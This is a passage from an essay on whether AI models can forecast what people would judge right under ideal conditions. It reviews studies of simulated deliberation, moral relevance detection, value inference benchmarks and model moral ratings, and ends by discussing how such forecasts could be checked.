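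Newer models also do badly. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested six of them, including GPT-6-luna, on a 2017 poll about whether South Korea should finish building two nuclear reactors. Each model played 498 personas built from real respondents' records. Among panel members who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57.0 per cent to 59.3 after they received information, and was 59.2 after three days of deliberation. In GPT-6-luna's simulation, support fell from 69.5 per cent to 63.3 and then to 45.0. All six models ended with a majority against the reactors. The simulated discussion was much thinner than the real one, but the models had mostly failed to match the panel's opinions even before it began.

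Seeing other participants' remarks made little difference to the personas' final positions. When each persona saw only its own earlier remarks, the final shares were within 9 points of those from the group discussions. In every model, fewer personas changed sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no named source.

In a separate experiment on Korean environmental and family policy, GPT-6-sol's discussion groups ended in similar places on six of seven questions, whether their members all started on one side, all started on the other, or were evenly split. The groups ended on the side that most of the model's personas had favoured before discussion, and on five of the seven questions the real population's view fell outside the range where the groups ended. The agreement probably came from the model's own leaning, so it isn't good evidence of the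 agreement that ideal conditions should produce on Firth's or Smith's view.

Both studies tested role-play, and neither reports asking a model directly to forecast the average opinion after deliberation. Dillion and colleagues found that direct questions generally worked better than role-play for predicting present opinion. A direct forecast might do better here too, provided the model hadn't already been exposed to the result. All six models in the Korean study already had information about which way the real panel had decided.

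### Finding the relevant fact and the underlying value

An omniscient observer knows thousands of facts about a chicken shed, but most of them, such as the colour of the doors, don't matter morally. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can pick out the facts that do. Six models and some lay people answered questions about moral scenarios, and nearly 600 assessors in each of two experiments compared pairs of answers. On 12 scenarios from published research, several models identified what was morally relevant better than the lay people did. The researchers estimated that an assessor would prefer GPT-4o's answer to a lay person's about 58 per cent of the time.

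The other experiment used 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win only about 41 per cent of comparisons. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people. The researchers had chosen the best of several human answers for each scenario but used each model's first, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the result suggests that when scenarios are tidy, as most in moral datasets are, the model is spared part of an ideal observer's task, which is to pick out the relevant features.

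Professional philosophers also answered the new scenarios, and assessors didn't rate their answers above those of lay people. Philosophers might be no better at this, or crowdworkers might be unable to recognize better reasoning. A network trained on such ratings would learn what the assessors found convincing.

Lewis's theory depends on the desires people want to have, so a network also has to infer deeper values from everyday choices. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a patient who always picks doctors who explain the treatment options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has inferred what the patient values will look for any doctor who explains things well, but one that has learned only the pattern in specialty will recommend family doctors.

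The benchmark creates such coincidences on purpose. A model sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers, say, a harm-avoiding option in formal language to a just option in informal language. It must then predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language. Nine models predicted the choice that matched the value in only 30 per cent of cases, where guessing would give 50. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure only to 33 per cent.

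The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model that follows the language is still consistent with them. When the model has been told to follow the value, though, following the language is an error. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could match options to values when told which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from choices. Their checks with human participants also named the values, so they don't show how well people would make that inference. The models they tested are also old by now.

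### When a model departs from human opinion

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). A representative sample of Americans had already rated the same descriptions. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In another, a girl takes the car after curfew against her father's orders. The models tended to be harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty and disobedience. For almost every developer, the larger and more capable models gave ratings further from the human ones.

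Kirgis asked for the models' own ratings, not for predictions of what Americans would say, so this doesn't conflict with the finding that models have become very good at such predictions. If M is a model's rating, s the average human rating and z the rating people would give under ideal conditions, then

M − s = (M − z) + (z − s)

Kirgis measured the left-hand side. Nobody has measured either term on the right, the model's error or the amount by which people's ratings would change under ideal conditions. Suppose people rate the employee's joke 2.0 and a model rates it 1.2. The model is closer to the ideal rating than people are if that rating is 1.0, but further from it if it is 2.5. The difference between the model's rating and people's is −0.8 in both cases.

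The trend isn't clear evidence of improvement. More capable models know more and reason better, but they also go through more training in how to answer, and models from the same developer tended to resemble one another. Kirgis suspects that training in honesty might explain the leniency about disloyalty, though the study can't show at which stage of training the differences arose. The people who deliberated in Dallas moved left on some issues and right on others, so their shifts don't show whether the trend is an improvement either.

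LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that no benchmark can measure whether an AI is ethical. A benchmark needs correct answers to compare outputs with, so anyone who builds one has already assumed something about what makes moral answers correct. For example, comparing a driverless car's decisions with the Moral Machine data measures how closely they match the participants' opinions. A close match would show that the decisions are right only if those opinions were a good guide to moral facts, and philosophers dispute whether moral facts exist. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend measuring agreement with stated values instead, and saying whose values they are.

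If the identity claim is true, their conclusion is too strong, because there are facts about what people would endorse under ideal conditions even if nobody has a list of them. But they are right that the choice of theory comes first. Someone who thinks right and wrong depend on what Americans now believe should conclude from Kirgis's results that moral accuracy has been falling as models improve, while someone who accepts Firth's theory can't say whether it has risen or fallen.

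LaCroix and Luccioni also point out that even if we had the correct answers, a benchmark would miss many rare situations that an AI might face. This is a problem for the whole approach, since a forecast of idealized verdicts would be most useful in unfamiliar cases.

### Which forecasts people could check

The network's forecasts are easiest to check on Brandt's view, because actual people can come close to meeting his conditions. An engineer could record the network's forecast, recruit shoppers with no stake in farming, show them a chicken shed and the farm's accounts, and ask for their verdicts a few days later. The sample has to be large. With 100 shoppers, a share near 70 per cent has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so the engineer could barely distinguish a forecast of 62 from one of 70. With 1,000 shoppers, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is small enough to tell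 them apart. The engineer would also have to run the test separately in each society whose qualified judges might react differently.

The engineer could also use the same visit to partly test a forecast on Lewis's theory, by asking what the shoppers would want to want. On Street's view, the engineer needs only the one shopper whose values are in question. That shopper can learn the facts and say what follows, but may reason badly or be swayed by how the facts are presented, so someone other than the network should choose how to present them.

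A Scanlonian forecast can only partly be tested this way. Workers can confirm that the network has listed the objections they would raise, but no poll can settle whether those objections are reasonable. Nobody can go behind Rawls's veil of ignorance to test a forecast of what the parties would choose, but philosophers can check the argument for it.

Firth's and Smith's views are the hardest to test because they concern every possible ideal observer or rational agent. If well-informed visitors to the shed stayed divided, that would be some evidence against a forecast that all ideal observers would condemn buying the chicken. Even if the visitors all condemned it, other possible observers might react differently.

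All of these checks work best at what Yudkowsky calls a short distance, where people would readily agree with the result once someone explained it. If a network predicted that fully informed people would prefer galaxy Joe's tiny machines to a world of happy puppies, no visit or weekend of discussion would make anyone informed enough to confirm the prediction.
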